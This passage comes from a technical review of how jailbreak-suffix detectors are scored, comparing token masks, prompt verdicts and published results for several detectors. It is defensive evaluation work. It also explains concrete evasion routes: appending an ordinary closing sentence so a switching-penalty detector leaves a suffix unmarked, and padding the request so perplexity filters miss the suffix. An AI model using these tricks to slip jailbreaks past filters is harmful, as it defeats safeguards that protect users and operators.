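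Dividing the numerator and denominator by $TP+FP+FN$ gives the second form. An IoU of 0.5 always corresponds to an F1 of 0.67, and an IoU of 0.8 to an F1 of 0.89.

Precision and recall are more useful than IoU because they separate missed suffix tokens from wrongly flagged ones. A mask that covers half the suffix and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, as does a mask that covers the whole suffix and an equal number of other tokens. If a system deleted the marked tokens, the first mask would leave half the attack in place, while the second would remove much of the user's text.

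### Pooling tokens or averaging prompts

The identity fails when an evaluator scores each prompt separately and averages the results. Suppose a test set has two attacks, one with a 20-token suffix and one with a 180-token suffix, and neither detector flags any tokens outside the suffixes.

| Detector | Marked in short suffix | Marked in long suffix | Pooled IoU | Mean IoU | Pooled F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
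| A | 20 of 20 | 60 of 180 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Pooling puts B far ahead because the long suffix supplies 90% of the suffix tokens, but A leads under averaging because B misses one of the two attacks entirely.

A's mean IoU of 0.67 would convert to an F1 of 0.80, but its mean F1 is 0.75. F1 rises steeply with IoU at low values and more slowly at high ones, so uneven results pull the mean F1 below the value that the identity gives. The two means can even rank detectors differently. A third detector with IoUs of 0.6 and 0.7 on these prompts has a lower mean IoU than A, at 0.65, but a higher mean F1, at 0.79. Reporting both means therefore gives some indication of how uneven a detector's results are, though a histogram of the per-prompt IoUs would show this more clearly.

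Averaging by prompt is the better default, since each prompt is one attempt by an attacker. Pooling tokens across prompts also gives more weight to attack families with longer suffixes. If one family has 200 suffixes of 20 tokens and another has 200 of 100 tokens, the second contributes 83% of the suffix tokens.

Readers can use the identity to check whether a paper pooled its tokens or averaged scores by prompt. The F1 and IoU pairs reported by Hu et al. and Forough et al. satisfy it to within rounding, which suggests that both pooled their tokens (Forough et al. within each fold). If they had averaged by prompt, and the IoUs had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean F1 would have been about 0.014 lower than the identity gives for the mean IoU.

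### Benign prompts and empty masks

A benign prompt has no suffix tokens, so if the detector correctly marks none, TP, FP and FN are all zero and the IoU is 0/0. The SemEval-2021 toxic spans task, in which systems marked the offensive words in online comments, had the same problem with comments that had no span marked in the ground truth. Such a comment scored 1 if the system marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything.

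This convention suits a contest, but on a suffix benchmark it rewards a detector that never marks a token. Such a detector would average 0.5 on a balanced set, and 0.96 on a stream in which 4.2% of prompts are attacks.

Pooling the benign tokens with the rest creates a different problem, because the score then depends on the number of benign prompts. Suppose a detector perfectly marks 1,000 suffixes of 20 tokens each, but also flags 1% of the tokens in 30-token benign prompts. Its pooled IoU is 0.99 with 1,000 benign prompts, while the same detector scores 0.40 with 100,000.

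It is cleaner to compute IoU only on attacked prompts and to score benign tokens by false positive rate, with one rate for tokens in benign prompts and another for the request tokens in attacked prompts. The second rate measures how much of the user's own text a filter would remove. For a windowed detector, it is often higher than the first because some chunks span the boundary between the request and the suffix.

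### Masks that take no skill

Let $q$ be the suffix's share of all the tokens scored. A detector that flags every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of $q$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q} \qquad \text{IoU} = q$$

This has the same form as the trivial score for whole prompts, with $q$ in place of prevalence. The schematic prompt's trivial score rises from 0.77 to 0.94 if the same request is followed by a 100-token suffix, and falls to 0.16 if the original suffix is kept and 200 tokens of harmless text are added in front. An F1 of 0.9 could therefore be excellent or below the trivial score, depending on how the builder made the prompts.

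When a paper does not report $q$, readers can recover it from the token accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$q = \frac{1-A}{1 + R/P - 2R}$$

For GuardNet's token scores on LLM-Fuzzer, this gives an adversarial share of about 0.44, so flagging every token would score an F1 of about 0.61, compared with GuardNet's 0.75. The same calculation gives a share of 0.22 for Dynamic Attention, the token-level baseline in Forough and colleagues' comparison, which looks for unusual attention patterns. On the two PLeak datasets, the shares are 0.23 and 0.28 for GuardNet and 0.14 and 0.16 for the baseline. These differences are too large to be explained by rounding. The two methods seem to have been tested on different sets of tokens, perhaps because they use different tokenisers or because some prompts were left out for one of them, so their F1 scores are not strictly comparable.

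A detector can also score well by exploiting the suffix's position. If every suffix in the test set ends the prompt, a rule that flags only the last token always lands inside the suffix. Its F1 is only $2/(\ell+1)$ for a suffix of $\ell$ tokens, or 0.10 for 20 tokens, but it is perfect on any measure based only on whether the flagged tokens fall inside the suffix. If every suffix also has exactly 20 tokens, flagging the last 20 tokens gives an IoU of 1.

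Punctuation can also reveal the boundary between request and suffix. In the three attacks that Hu and colleagues print, the request ends with a full stop and the suffix follows. Marking everything after the first full stop produces the correct mask for all three, and an empty mask for the same requests without a suffix.

Time series researchers have encountered the position problem before. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that anomalies in a widely used Yahoo dataset cluster toward the end of each series, so a naive algorithm that labels the last point as anomalous has an excellent chance of being right. It called this run-to-failure bias, because many machines are monitored until they break. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests that the bias may be intrinsic to the task, since systems go from normal to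 abnormal more often than the reverse.

Suffix attacks are an even clearer case, because a suffix comes last by definition. But an attacker can still add a polite closing sentence after the suffix, so a benchmark should include some prompts like this and record whether the attack still works. These prompts would also test a rule that Khachaturov and Mullins apply after classifying a prompt's segments. If a single flagged segment has unflagged segments on both sides, their system treats the flag as a mistake and removes it. They argue that real suffixes rarely sit between stretches of ordinary text because the attack would stop working, and the added prompts could show whether this is true.

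### Where the change-point detector's alarms fall

In the most prominent location result of 2026, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that 79.6% of the prompts flagged by the change-point detector were attacks whose alarms all fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. They tested the detectors on LLaMA-2-7B, each at the threshold that gave its best F1. The percentages are shares of all flagged prompts, including benign prompts and attacks in which any alarm touched the request.

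Benign prompts have no suffix, so false alarms on them lower the "in-suffix" figure regardless of how the detector performs on attacks. The last column of the table excludes these false alarms. The bottom row shows results for a rule that flags the last token of every prompt in the balanced set.

| Detector | Attack, alarms only in suffix | Attack, some alarm touches request | Benign prompt | Only in suffix, as share of flagged attacks |
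|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Windowed perplexity, 1 token | 46% | 14% | 39% | 76% |
| Windowed perplexity, 5 tokens | 40% | 23% | 37% | 63% |
| Windowed perplexity, 10 tokens | 24% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Windowed perplexity, 15 tokens | 39% | 28% | 34% | 58% |
| Windowed perplexity, 20 tokens | 17% | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| Last token of every prompt | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

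Among flagged attacks, the change-point detector scores 100% on this measure, and windowed perplexity scores between 31% and 76%. The detector's 79.6% is its precision on whole prompts, because none of its alarms on attacks came early. Its headline lead over one-token windows, the best of the five, is 33 percentage points. About 19 of those points come from fewer false alarms on benign prompts and 14 from locating attacks more accurately.

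The rule that flags the last token has a higher in-suffix share than every version of windowed perplexity, without using the text. Replacing the change-point detector's alarm position with the last token, while keeping its verdict on each prompt, would still give a share of 79.6%. So the measure shows that the detector does not fire early, but not that it finds the suffix better than a fixed guess.

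Wide windows are at a further disadvantage because a 20-token chunk counts as touching the request even if it holds only one request token. The chunk where the suffix begins will include some request text in 19 of 20 alignments. The change-point detector's alarms are one token wide, so they cannot overlap both the request and the suffix. One-token windows, at 76% to 100%, are therefore the fairer comparison.

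Even that figure is uncertain. The chart on Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster appears to show one-token windows at 62% in the suffix and 31% on benign prompts, which would be about 90% of flagged attacks. The chart's other bars match the paper. If the poster is right, the lead in location shrinks to about 10 points.

The detector's slowness also helps it avoid raising alarms before the suffix starts. At the poster's threshold of 43.9, a 12-token request could trigger an alarm only if its standardised entropy averaged about 3.7, so most requests probably end before the detector can raise one. Changing the slack $k$ from 0 to $-0.5$ lowers the in-suffix share to 78.0%, because the extra alarms include more benign prompts. No alarm comes early at either setting.

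### Onset error, detection delay and coverage

Three other measures describe what the in-suffix share leaves out. Here $\nu$ is the true onset, $\hat\nu$ is the estimated onset and $\tau$ is the step at which the detector raises its alarm.

$$\text{onset error} = \hat\nu - \nu \qquad \text{delay} = \tau - \nu \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{suffix tokens marked}}{\text{suffix tokens}}$$

A negative onset error means the estimated onset falls inside the request. Coverage is token recall computed for one prompt, so it should be reported with a false positive rate.

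On the schematic prompt, where $\nu = 13$, the change-point detector had $\hat\nu = 14$ and $\tau = 21$. Windowed perplexity with 10-token chunks flagged every token from 11 onward, so its $\hat\nu$ is 11. Its $\tau$ is 20 because the first flagged chunk's mean cannot be computed until token 20.

| Detector | Tokens marked | Alarms only in suffix? | Onset error | Delay | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
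| Change-point, from estimated onset | 14 to 32 | Yes | +1 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Windowed perplexity, 10 tokens | 11 to 32 | No | −2 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Last token | 32 | Yes | +19 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Every token | 1 to 32 | No | −12 | −12 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Windowed perplexity fails the in-suffix test here despite an IoU of 0.91, while the last-token rule passes with an IoU of only 0.05. The choice of mask also affects the scores, since the change-point detector's coverage would drop from 0.95 to 0.60 if it marked tokens from its alarm instead of its onset estimate.

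Alshaalan and Rodrigues define the onset estimate but don't report its error, the delay, or the coverage. They recorded each suffix's start and length, so calculating these measures would need no new data.

Onset error and delay can be computed only for attacks that the detector flags. A detector that catches only obvious suffixes could have a tiny median error, so a benchmark should report the share of attacks flagged alongside the error. Coverage can include missed attacks by scoring them as zero. For onset error, the median absolute error and the share of errors within five tokens are more informative than the mean, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean and one very long prompt can dominate it.

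Detection delay matters less here than in most uses of change-point methods. A factory needs an alarm before more faulty parts come off the line, but a chat service usually has the whole message before the model starts to answer, so an alarm at token 21 is as good as one at token 32. Delay is still worth reporting, because a detector that typically needs 30 tokens to raise an alarm will miss most 20-token suffixes.

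### Partial overlap in other fields

The in-suffix share gives full credit for a single alarm in the right place. Time-series researchers have long used a similar convention called point adjustment, which counts an entire true anomaly as flagged if the detector flags any point in it. On the schematic prompt, point adjustment would raise F1 from 0.10 to 1.00 for a detector that marks one suffix token.

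Random guessing scores well under this rule when anomalies are long. If 12-token requests have 100-token suffixes, a detector that flags 5% of tokens at random has a pooled F1 of about 0.09. Its chance of flagging at least one token in a given suffix is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, so point adjustment raises its F1 to about 0.99. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a time-series detector, lists point adjustment and threshold tuning among the practices that inflate scores. It drops the adjustment and adds four measures that do not depend on a threshold.

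A threshold-free measure such as AUROC would help with masks too. Forough and colleagues tested GuardNet and Dynamic Attention on PLeak prompts built from film reviews. The two methods had token-level AUROCs of 98.8% and 98.3%, but their F1 scores were 17 points apart. Dynamic Attention had 97% precision but only 60% recall, so a lower threshold would probably have closed much of the gap.

Range-based precision and recall are a compromise between counting single points and crediting whole anomalies. They give some credit for finding an anomaly at all and more for covering more of it. They can also weight its early part more heavily and penalize a detector for splitting one anomaly into several fragments. The evaluator has to choose the weights, and different choices can change which detector ranks first. A suffix benchmark has at most one true span per prompt, so it can report the components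 separately: whether the detector flagged any of the suffix, how much it covered, and in how many fragments. The fragment count can distinguish masks that have the same IoU. Marking every second token of a 20-token suffix and marking its last ten tokens both give an IoU of 0.5, but the first mask has ten fragments and the second has one.

The toxic spans task also scored characters instead of tokens, which makes results comparable between tokenisers. In the earlier example, the harmless suffix "s ]] kettle" was three tokens under tokeniser A and five under tokeniser B. A detector that marks only the last word, with its leading space, covers 0.33 of the suffix in A's tokens, 0.40 in B's, and 0.64 in characters. Hu and colleagues use token scores to compare versions of their detector that use GPT-2 with versions that use Llama 2, although the two families split text differently. Scoring characters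 would put all the versions on one scale, but would give long words more weight.

### Matching the measure to the use

If a person will review the flagged passage, precision and the number of fragments matter more than full coverage, because scattered false marks waste the reviewer's attention while small errors at the edge do little harm. Hu and colleagues colour each token by its estimated probability of belonging to the suffix, which gives the reviewer a heatmap of the prompt. These probabilities should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the tokens given a probability near 80% belong to a suffix. The method treats suffix tokens as random draws from the printable vocabulary, an assumption that fits gibberish but would probably make the probabilities far too low on fluent suffixes.

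For a system that alters the prompt, the natural measures are coverage and the false positive rate on request tokens, but neither measures whether the altered prompt is safe. Forough and colleagues define the cleaned prompt as the unflagged tokens alone, but their algorithm replaces each flagged token with a neutral placeholder. The two versions may affect the model differently, and the paper reports no test of the model's replies to either.

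Khachaturov and Mullins do test the replies. Their system deletes the flagged segments and relies on the model to refuse the remaining request, and they report that this cuts the attacks' success rate to below 4%. This measure is the closest to what an operator wants, but it needs controls because an attack can fail even if the flagging is inaccurate. The filter may delete the request along with the suffix, which is possible because their labelling rule counts a segment containing part of both as wholly malicious. Or the suffix may be so fragile that deleting almost any part of it would have worked. Some defences rely on that fragility, including one Khachaturov and Mullins describe that changes random tokens and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts.

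Five runs for each attack would separate these explanations:

| Prompt sent to the model | Reply that counts as a pass | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | Refusal | Confirms that the model needs a suffix to comply |
| Harmful request with suffix | Compliance | Confirms that the suffix works |
| The same prompt after filtering | Refusal | Tests the filter |
| The same prompt with as many tokens deleted at random | Compliance | Checks that location made the difference |
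| Harmless request with the same suffix, after filtering | A useful answer | Checks that the request survived |

The filter's success rate should include only attacks that pass the first two runs. If random deletion stops nearly as many attacks as the filter does, locating the suffix accurately adds little security, although it may still preserve more of the user's request. A sixth run that deletes exactly the true suffix would give the best result any mask could achieve with that model.

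## Why can scores for prompts and scores for tokens diverge?

Hu and colleagues flag a prompt if their detector marks at least one of its tokens. A detector that correctly marks just one token in each attack therefore has perfect prompt-level recall, even if its token-level recall is very low.

On benign prompts, the same rule turns rare token errors into frequent false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly marks each ordinary token with probability $f$, independently of the others. The probability that it flags a benign prompt of $n$ tokens is

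$$1-(1-f)^n$$

When $f$ is 0.1%, the detector flags 9.5% of benign 100-token prompts and 63% of benign 1,000-token prompts, but token F1 hardly changes. The table assumes 1,000 benign prompts and 1,000 attacks with 20-token suffixes, which the detector marks perfectly.

| Length of each benign prompt | Wrongly marked tokens | Token F1 | Benign prompts flagged | Sequence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
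| 100 tokens | 100 | 0.998 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 0.98 | 63% | 0.76 |

To flag no more than 1% of the 1,000-token prompts, the detector could wrongly mark only about one ordinary token in 100,000.

Real errors are not independent. A pasted line of code may contain ten improbable tokens in a row, and a detector that marks one of them will probably mark the rest. If wrong marks always came in runs of ten, the detector would make a tenth as many separate errors, so it would flag about 10% of the 1,000-token prompts instead of 63%. The token false positive rate would be the same. A benchmark therefore has to measure false alarms directly on whole prompts of several lengths.

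Token decisions can be combined in other ways. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a general form in which one function classifies each token and another combines the results into a decision about the whole text. The second function could require three marked tokens instead of one. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly marked, this would reduce the share of clean 1,000-token prompts that are flagged from 63% to 8%. A detector that found only half the tokens of each 20-token suffix would still flag nearly every attack. But requiring three marked tokens would not prevent false alarms when errors come in runs of ten.

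### A penalty for switching

Hu and colleagues deal with isolated errors inside the token detector itself. They assume that each token comes from one of two sources, a language model or a uniform distribution over printable tokens. If the language model produced token $i$, the cost is its surprisal $s_i$. If the uniform distribution produced it, the cost is $\log V$, where $V$ is the number of printable tokens. The mask $c$ has $c_i = 1$ for tokens assigned to the suffix, and the detector picks the mask with the lowest total cost:

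$$\min_{c}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i\log V\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i| \;+\; \mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The term with $\lambda$ adds a penalty each time the mask switches between 0 and 1, which favours long runs over scattered marks. The term with $\mu$ sets the prior, which is how readily the detector assigns tokens to a suffix before taking the tokens themselves into account. A negative $\mu$ lowers the penalty for marking a token.

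Marking a token with surprisal $s_i$ lowers the objective by $s_i - (\log V + \mu)$, before any switching penalty. The default settings are $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$. If $V$ is 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, $\log V$ is 10.8 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms), so marking lowers the objective only for tokens with a surprisal above 9.8 nats.

If the suffix tokens average 12 nats, each one lowers the cost by about 2.2. A suffix at the end of the prompt needs one switch, so the detector marks it only if the tokens together save more than 20 nats, which takes 10 tokens. A suffix in the middle needs a second switch where ordinary text resumes, so the saving has to exceed 40 nats, which takes 19 tokens. These lengths depend heavily on the surprisal:

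| Mean surprisal of the suffix | Tokens needed at the end | Tokens needed in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 19 |
| 11 | 17 | 34 |
| 10.5 | 30 | 59 |

At these settings, the detector misses any suffix whose tokens all have a surprisal below 9.8, however long the suffix is. It would therefore miss a fluent suffix completely.

An attacker can exploit the difference between the last two columns. Suppose a 15-token suffix averages 12 nats per token, so that marking it saves about 33 nats. The detector marks the suffix if it comes at the end of the prompt. But if the attacker adds a closing sentence of ten ordinary tokens with a mean surprisal of 3 nats, the detector must either incur a second switch penalty or mark the closing sentence too, which adds about 68 nats. In both cases marking the suffix is no longer worthwhile, so the mask stays empty and the prompt passes.

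Changing $\lambda$ moves the method between token-level and prompt-level detection. At $\lambda = 0$, the detector classifies every token separately and marks any with a probability below about 1 in 18,000, so one rare name is enough to flag a benign prompt. At a very large $\lambda$, the mask has to be all zeros or all ones, and the detector becomes a filter that flags prompts with a perplexity above about 18,000. At $\lambda = 20$, a single token in the middle of a prompt would need a surprisal of about 50 to be marked on its own, which practically never happens, so false alarms require a sustained run of improbable text.

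For a suffix at the end, this is the same as the change-point detector's running sum, except that it uses surprisal instead of entropy and subtracts 9.8 at every step. The detector marks a final run when the sum at the last token exceeds $\lambda$.

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ possible masks, but the detector can find the best one in time proportional to $n$. It goes through the prompt once, tracking the lowest objective value of any mask so far that ends in 0 and the lowest of any that ends in 1. At each new token, it updates both values by choosing whichever of staying or switching gives the lower result. It then works backwards from the last token to recover the best mask.

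### Probabilities in place of labels

Another version of the method gives each mask a probability proportional to $e^{-C(c)}$, where $C(c)$ is the mask's total cost in the formula above. A mask whose total cost is $d$ nats lower is therefore $e^d$ times as probable. Suppose each request token in the schematic prompt has a surprisal of 3 and each of the 20 suffix tokens has a surprisal of 12. The correct mask's total cost is then 23.6 nats lower than the empty mask's, which makes the correct mask about 18 billion times as probable.

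The probability that a token belongs to the suffix is the total probability of all masks that include it. A mask that starts one token late is about a ninth as probable as the correct one. The first suffix token therefore gets a probability of about 0.89 and the second about 0.99, while the last request token gets about 0.001. The probability for the whole prompt is one minus the probability of the empty mask.

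Even within this version, the verdict and the mask can be inconsistent. For example, the empty mask for a prompt might have a probability of 0.4, and three masks that mark separate passages might have 0.2 each. The prompt then contains a suffix with probability 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 flags it. But no token has a probability above 0.2, so the same threshold marks no tokens. The cost-minimising version would select the empty mask, because it is the most probable, and classify the prompt as benign.

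Hu and colleagues report the probability of the empty mask for several prompts and call it a p-value. For the charity request with its suffix, it is $9.8 \times 10^{-28}$. This value depends on the prior that the user sets through $\lambda$ and $\mu$, so it is not a p-value in the usual statistical sense and does not give a false alarm rate.

### Perfect verdicts with imperfect masks

The experiments date from 2023 and cover only GCG suffixes, although Hu and colleagues presented the paper at an ICLR workshop in 2025. On 107 attacks and 107 benign prompts, both versions classified every prompt correctly with each of the eight language models they tried. The token scores varied, as these results for the cost-minimising version show:

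| Language model | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Sequence F1 | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, default settings | 20 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.892 | 0.984 | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| GPT-2 small, tuned | 15.89 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0.959 | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, tuned | 15.89 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 6.32 | −1.5 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

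The probabilistic version did slightly better with the default settings, reaching a token F1 of 0.940 and an IoU of 0.886. The largest GPT-2 model has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest but located suffixes no more accurately.

Tuning raised the IoU with GPT-2 small from 0.879 to 0.954. For every 100 suffix tokens, wrongly marked request tokens fell from about 12 to fewer than 1, while missed suffix tokens rose from about 2 to 4. A filter that deletes marked tokens would therefore leave much more of the user's request intact. The sequence score was already 1.00 before tuning, so anyone who looked only at that score would have seen no reason to tune.

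Hu and colleagues tried 41 values of $\lambda$ and 21 of $\mu$ and kept the pair with the highest IoU for each model. They do not mention a held-out set. If they searched on the same 107 attacks, then 0.954 is the best of 861 results on the test data. Tuning only two settings probably inflates the score only slightly, but measuring the effect would require a second set of attacks.

All the wrong marks were on requests followed by a suffix, because a marked token in any benign prompt would have lowered the sequence score. A language model reads from left to right, so a request has the same surprisals whether or not a suffix follows. The extra marks must therefore come from the switching penalty. A mask that covers the entire prompt contains no switch, so if marking a short request adds less than $\lambda$ to the objective, marking everything gives a lower total than switching at the boundary.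 The detector then classifies the prompt correctly but wrongly marks every token of the user's request.

With $V$ at 50,000, this should almost never happen. Marking a 12-token request with a mean surprisal of 3.5 would add about 76 nats and remove only 20. But the uniform distribution that Hu and colleagues used may have covered far fewer tokens, since they call it a "uniform ASCII distribution" on their poster, after a basic set of characters. If $V$ were 300, marking the same request would add only about 14 nats, so the mask would cover it.

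Perfect recall also suggests that the published detector responded to shorter suffixes than the worked example implies. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a blog post that repeats the measurements of Alon and Kamfonas with GPT-2, found that 28-token suffixes with a perplexity of about 25,000 describe its GCG prompts well. With $V$ at 50,000 and the default settings, a suffix that improbable would need 66 tokens to be marked at the end of a prompt. The worked example still shows how $\lambda$ and $\mu$ interact.

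### Separate networks for verdict and mask

GuardNet uses one network to classify the prompt and another to mark its tokens, instead of flagging a prompt whenever any token is flagged, so either score can be higher than the other. Forough and colleagues also tested the networks on a new domain by training them on one set of PLeak prompts and testing them on the other.

| Test data | Training data | Prompt F1 | Token F1 | IoU |
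|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer | LLM-Fuzzer | 99.8% | 74.7% | 59.6% |
| PLeak, financial news | Financial news | 94.8% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| PLeak, financial news | Film reviews | 99.0% | 90.2% | 82.2% |
| PLeak, film reviews | Film reviews | 98.9% | 91.2% | 83.8% |
| PLeak, film reviews | Financial news | 95.5% | 91.6% | 84.6% |

On PLeak, the prompt score is about 99% after training on film reviews and about 95% after training on financial news, whichever set is used for testing, while the token score barely changes. Prompt recall is 100% in all four PLeak rows, so the four-point difference comes entirely from false alarms on benign prompts. After training on financial news, the first network wrongly flags about one benign prompt in ten, and the second network then runs on text that has no adversarial tokens.

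The gap between prompt and token scores is largest for LLM-Fuzzer. Its prompts are long role-play stories, which a classifier can recognise without identifying the words that the search changed, a much harder task. More than a third of the tokens that GuardNet marks are ordinary ones. Judging from the published figures, it marks about 40% of the ordinary tokens in these prompts, compared with 3% to 4% on PLeak. A better threshold would not close the gap, because AUROC is 100% for prompts and 83.0% for tokens.

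### Which tokens did the comparison cover?

On LLM-Fuzzer, the published accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ imply that about 44% of the scored tokens were adversarial for GuardNet and 22% for Dynamic Attention, so the two methods may not have been scored on the same text. The adversarial share equals the overall error rate, $1-A$, divided by the number of errors per adversarial token, which is the sum of $R/P - R$ false positives and $1-R$ misses.

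GuardNet's design suggests an explanation. Its token network runs only on prompts that the first network has flagged, which are nearly all attacks. If Forough and colleagues scored GuardNet on the flagged prompts and Dynamic Attention on all prompts, the benign prompts would lower the share of tokens that are adversarial in Dynamic Attention's test. Suppose the film-review attacks have 100 tokens in total, 28 of them adversarial. If each benign prompt is its attack without the adversarial tokens, the benign prompts add 72 ordinary tokens. The adversarial share then falls to 28 out of 172, or 16%, which is the share implied by Dynamic Attention's published figures.

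| Dataset | Share for GuardNet | Expected share over all prompts | Share for Dynamic Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak, financial news | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| PLeak, film reviews | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.22 |

The calculation for financial news also accounts for the benign prompts that GuardNet flagged by mistake. For LLM-Fuzzer, the lower figure applies if benign prompts are as long as the attacks, and the higher figure applies if they are shorter by the number of adversarial tokens. The lower figure fits, which is expected if LLM-Fuzzer mostly replaces words in a template and the benign prompt is the original template.

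This arithmetic is approximate because it uses rounded averages over five folds, and Forough and colleagues do not state which prompts each token score covers. If the explanation is right, the comparison favours GuardNet, because only Dynamic Attention could lose precision on benign prompts. If the tokens Dynamic Attention wrongly flagged on LLM-Fuzzer were spread evenly over all ordinary tokens, its precision on the attacks alone would be about 63% instead of 38%, and its F1 about 64% instead of 48%. GuardNet's lead in F1 would shrink from 27 points to about 10.

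### How a long request hides a suffix

A detector can also have the information it needs for a good mask and still reach the wrong verdict, as when harmless text dilutes the whole-prompt perplexity that Alon and Kamfonas measure. Let the request have $n_r$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_r$, and the suffix $n_s$ tokens with mean surprisal $m_s$. The logarithm of the prompt's perplexity is the mean over all tokens:

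$$\log \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{n_r m_r + n_s m_s}{n_r+n_s} = m_r + \frac{n_s}{n_r+n_s}\,(m_s-m_r)$$

The suffix raises the prompt's log-perplexity in proportion to its share of the tokens. For example, a request with a mean surprisal of 3.5 has a perplexity of 33 on its own, and an attacker might add a 20-token suffix with a mean surprisal of 9. If the request has 12 tokens, the suffix makes up 62.5% of the prompt and raises the perplexity to about 1,030. If the request has 300 tokens, the suffix makes up 6.25% and raises the perplexity only to about 47, well within the range of ordinary text.

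For a filter whose threshold has the logarithm $\theta$, the formula also gives the longest request at which the suffix still triggers it:

$$n_r = n_s\,\frac{m_s-\theta}{\theta-m_r}$$

With the same suffix, a threshold of 1,000 works for requests of up to 12 tokens, one of 200 for up to 41, and one of 100 for up to 79. A lower threshold therefore adds little protection against long requests, and it flags more benign prompts.

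None of this has to affect a token-level detector. If the suffix tokens have a surprisal near 9 and the request tokens near 3.5, a per-token threshold of 6 flags nearly the same tokens whether the request is short or long. A longer request may change the suffix's surprisals somewhat, because it gives the language model more context.

Dilution probably explains why, as Alon and Kamfonas noticed, the perplexity of their GCG prompts fell with length along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. The post *Detecting out of distribution text* reproduced this line by simulating prompts from only four quantities: the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix. The simulated points lay almost exactly over the real ones, even though the simulation assumes that the request does not affect the probabilities of the suffix tokens, which the post calls a big assumption. With the post's average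 values, a suffix raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token request from 10 to only about 12. In the post's real data, prompts near that length were also hard to distinguish from the same prompts without their suffixes.

The post therefore turned to single tokens and proposed subtracting entropy from surprisal. Because entropy is the expected surprisal, the difference averages zero in text distributed as the model predicts. A rare word scores lower where the model was already uncertain. On the post's GCG prompts, the difference was slightly negative for requests and strongly positive for suffixes, while entropy alone was about the same in both. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, however, found that their entropy-based sum rises rapidly on GCG suffixes. They used LLaMA-2 rather than GPT-2 and measured entropy relative to the system prompt, so the two results do not directly conflict, but they suggest testing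 an entropy-based detector on every model it is meant to protect.

### Weak evidence adds up

A prompt can be easy to classify even when its individual tokens are not. Suppose each token in a fluent suffix scores on average only 0.3 standard deviations higher than an ordinary token, and the scores are independent and normally distributed. The AUROC for single tokens is 0.58, barely above chance. Averaging over more tokens reduces the random variation but preserves the difference, so the average score of a 20-token suffix has an AUROC of 0.83 against the average of 20 ordinary tokens. With 100 tokens, the AUROC is 0.98.

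The same evidence therefore lets a detector classify the prompt much better than it can mark the suffix tokens. To locate such a suffix, a detector has to assume that the suffix is one continuous run and look for its start and end, as both the switching penalty and the running sum do. If it judged each token separately, its mask would miss many suffix tokens and flag many tokens outside the suffix.

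A detector that works well on whole prompts can miss attacks when it is run on small pieces of text. Jia and colleagues tested this with DataSentinel, which detects planted instructions. In one of their attack settings, it rarely misclassified whole samples but missed 81% of the contaminated segments when applied segment by segment. It seldom flagged clean segments. A short segment may hold too little evidence, or the detector may depend on context that the segment lacks.

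Choosing a detector by its prompt score can also mean choosing one that is worse at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that windowed perplexity has a prompt F1 between 0.72 and 0.74 with chunks of 1, 5, 10 or 15 tokens. F1 is highest with 15-token chunks, at 0.737, and is 0.734 with one-token chunks. Both figures vary by about 0.03 between folds, so the difference is negligible. An evaluator who picked the chunk size by F1 would still choose 15 tokens, and the share of flagged attacks with alarms only in the suffix would be 58%, compared with 76% for one-token chunks.

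## What ceilings do the scores reach, and what sets them?

A detector's scores can stop improving because the test is too easy, because the token labels are too imprecise to show when a detector marks the suffix more accurately, or because attacks and benign prompts overlap in the information the detector uses. In the first two cases, a better benchmark would reveal differences between detectors that the current scores hide. In the third, the limit applies to every detector that uses the same information, but one that uses different information might score higher.

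### Tests that every model passes

Hu and colleagues' detector classified all 107 attacks and 107 benign prompts correctly with each of its eight language models. The prompt-level scores therefore cannot rank the models, although the largest has about a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. The token scores do show a difference:

| Language model | Sequence F1 | IoU, cost-minimising version | IoU, probabilistic version |
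|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 1.00 | 0.9539 | 0.9548 |
| GPT-2 355M | 1.00 | 0.9529 | 0.9545 |
| GPT-2 774M | 1.00 | 0.9562 | 0.9562 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.00 | 0.9519 | 0.9516 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.9967 | 0.9967 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.00 | 0.9977 | 0.9977 |
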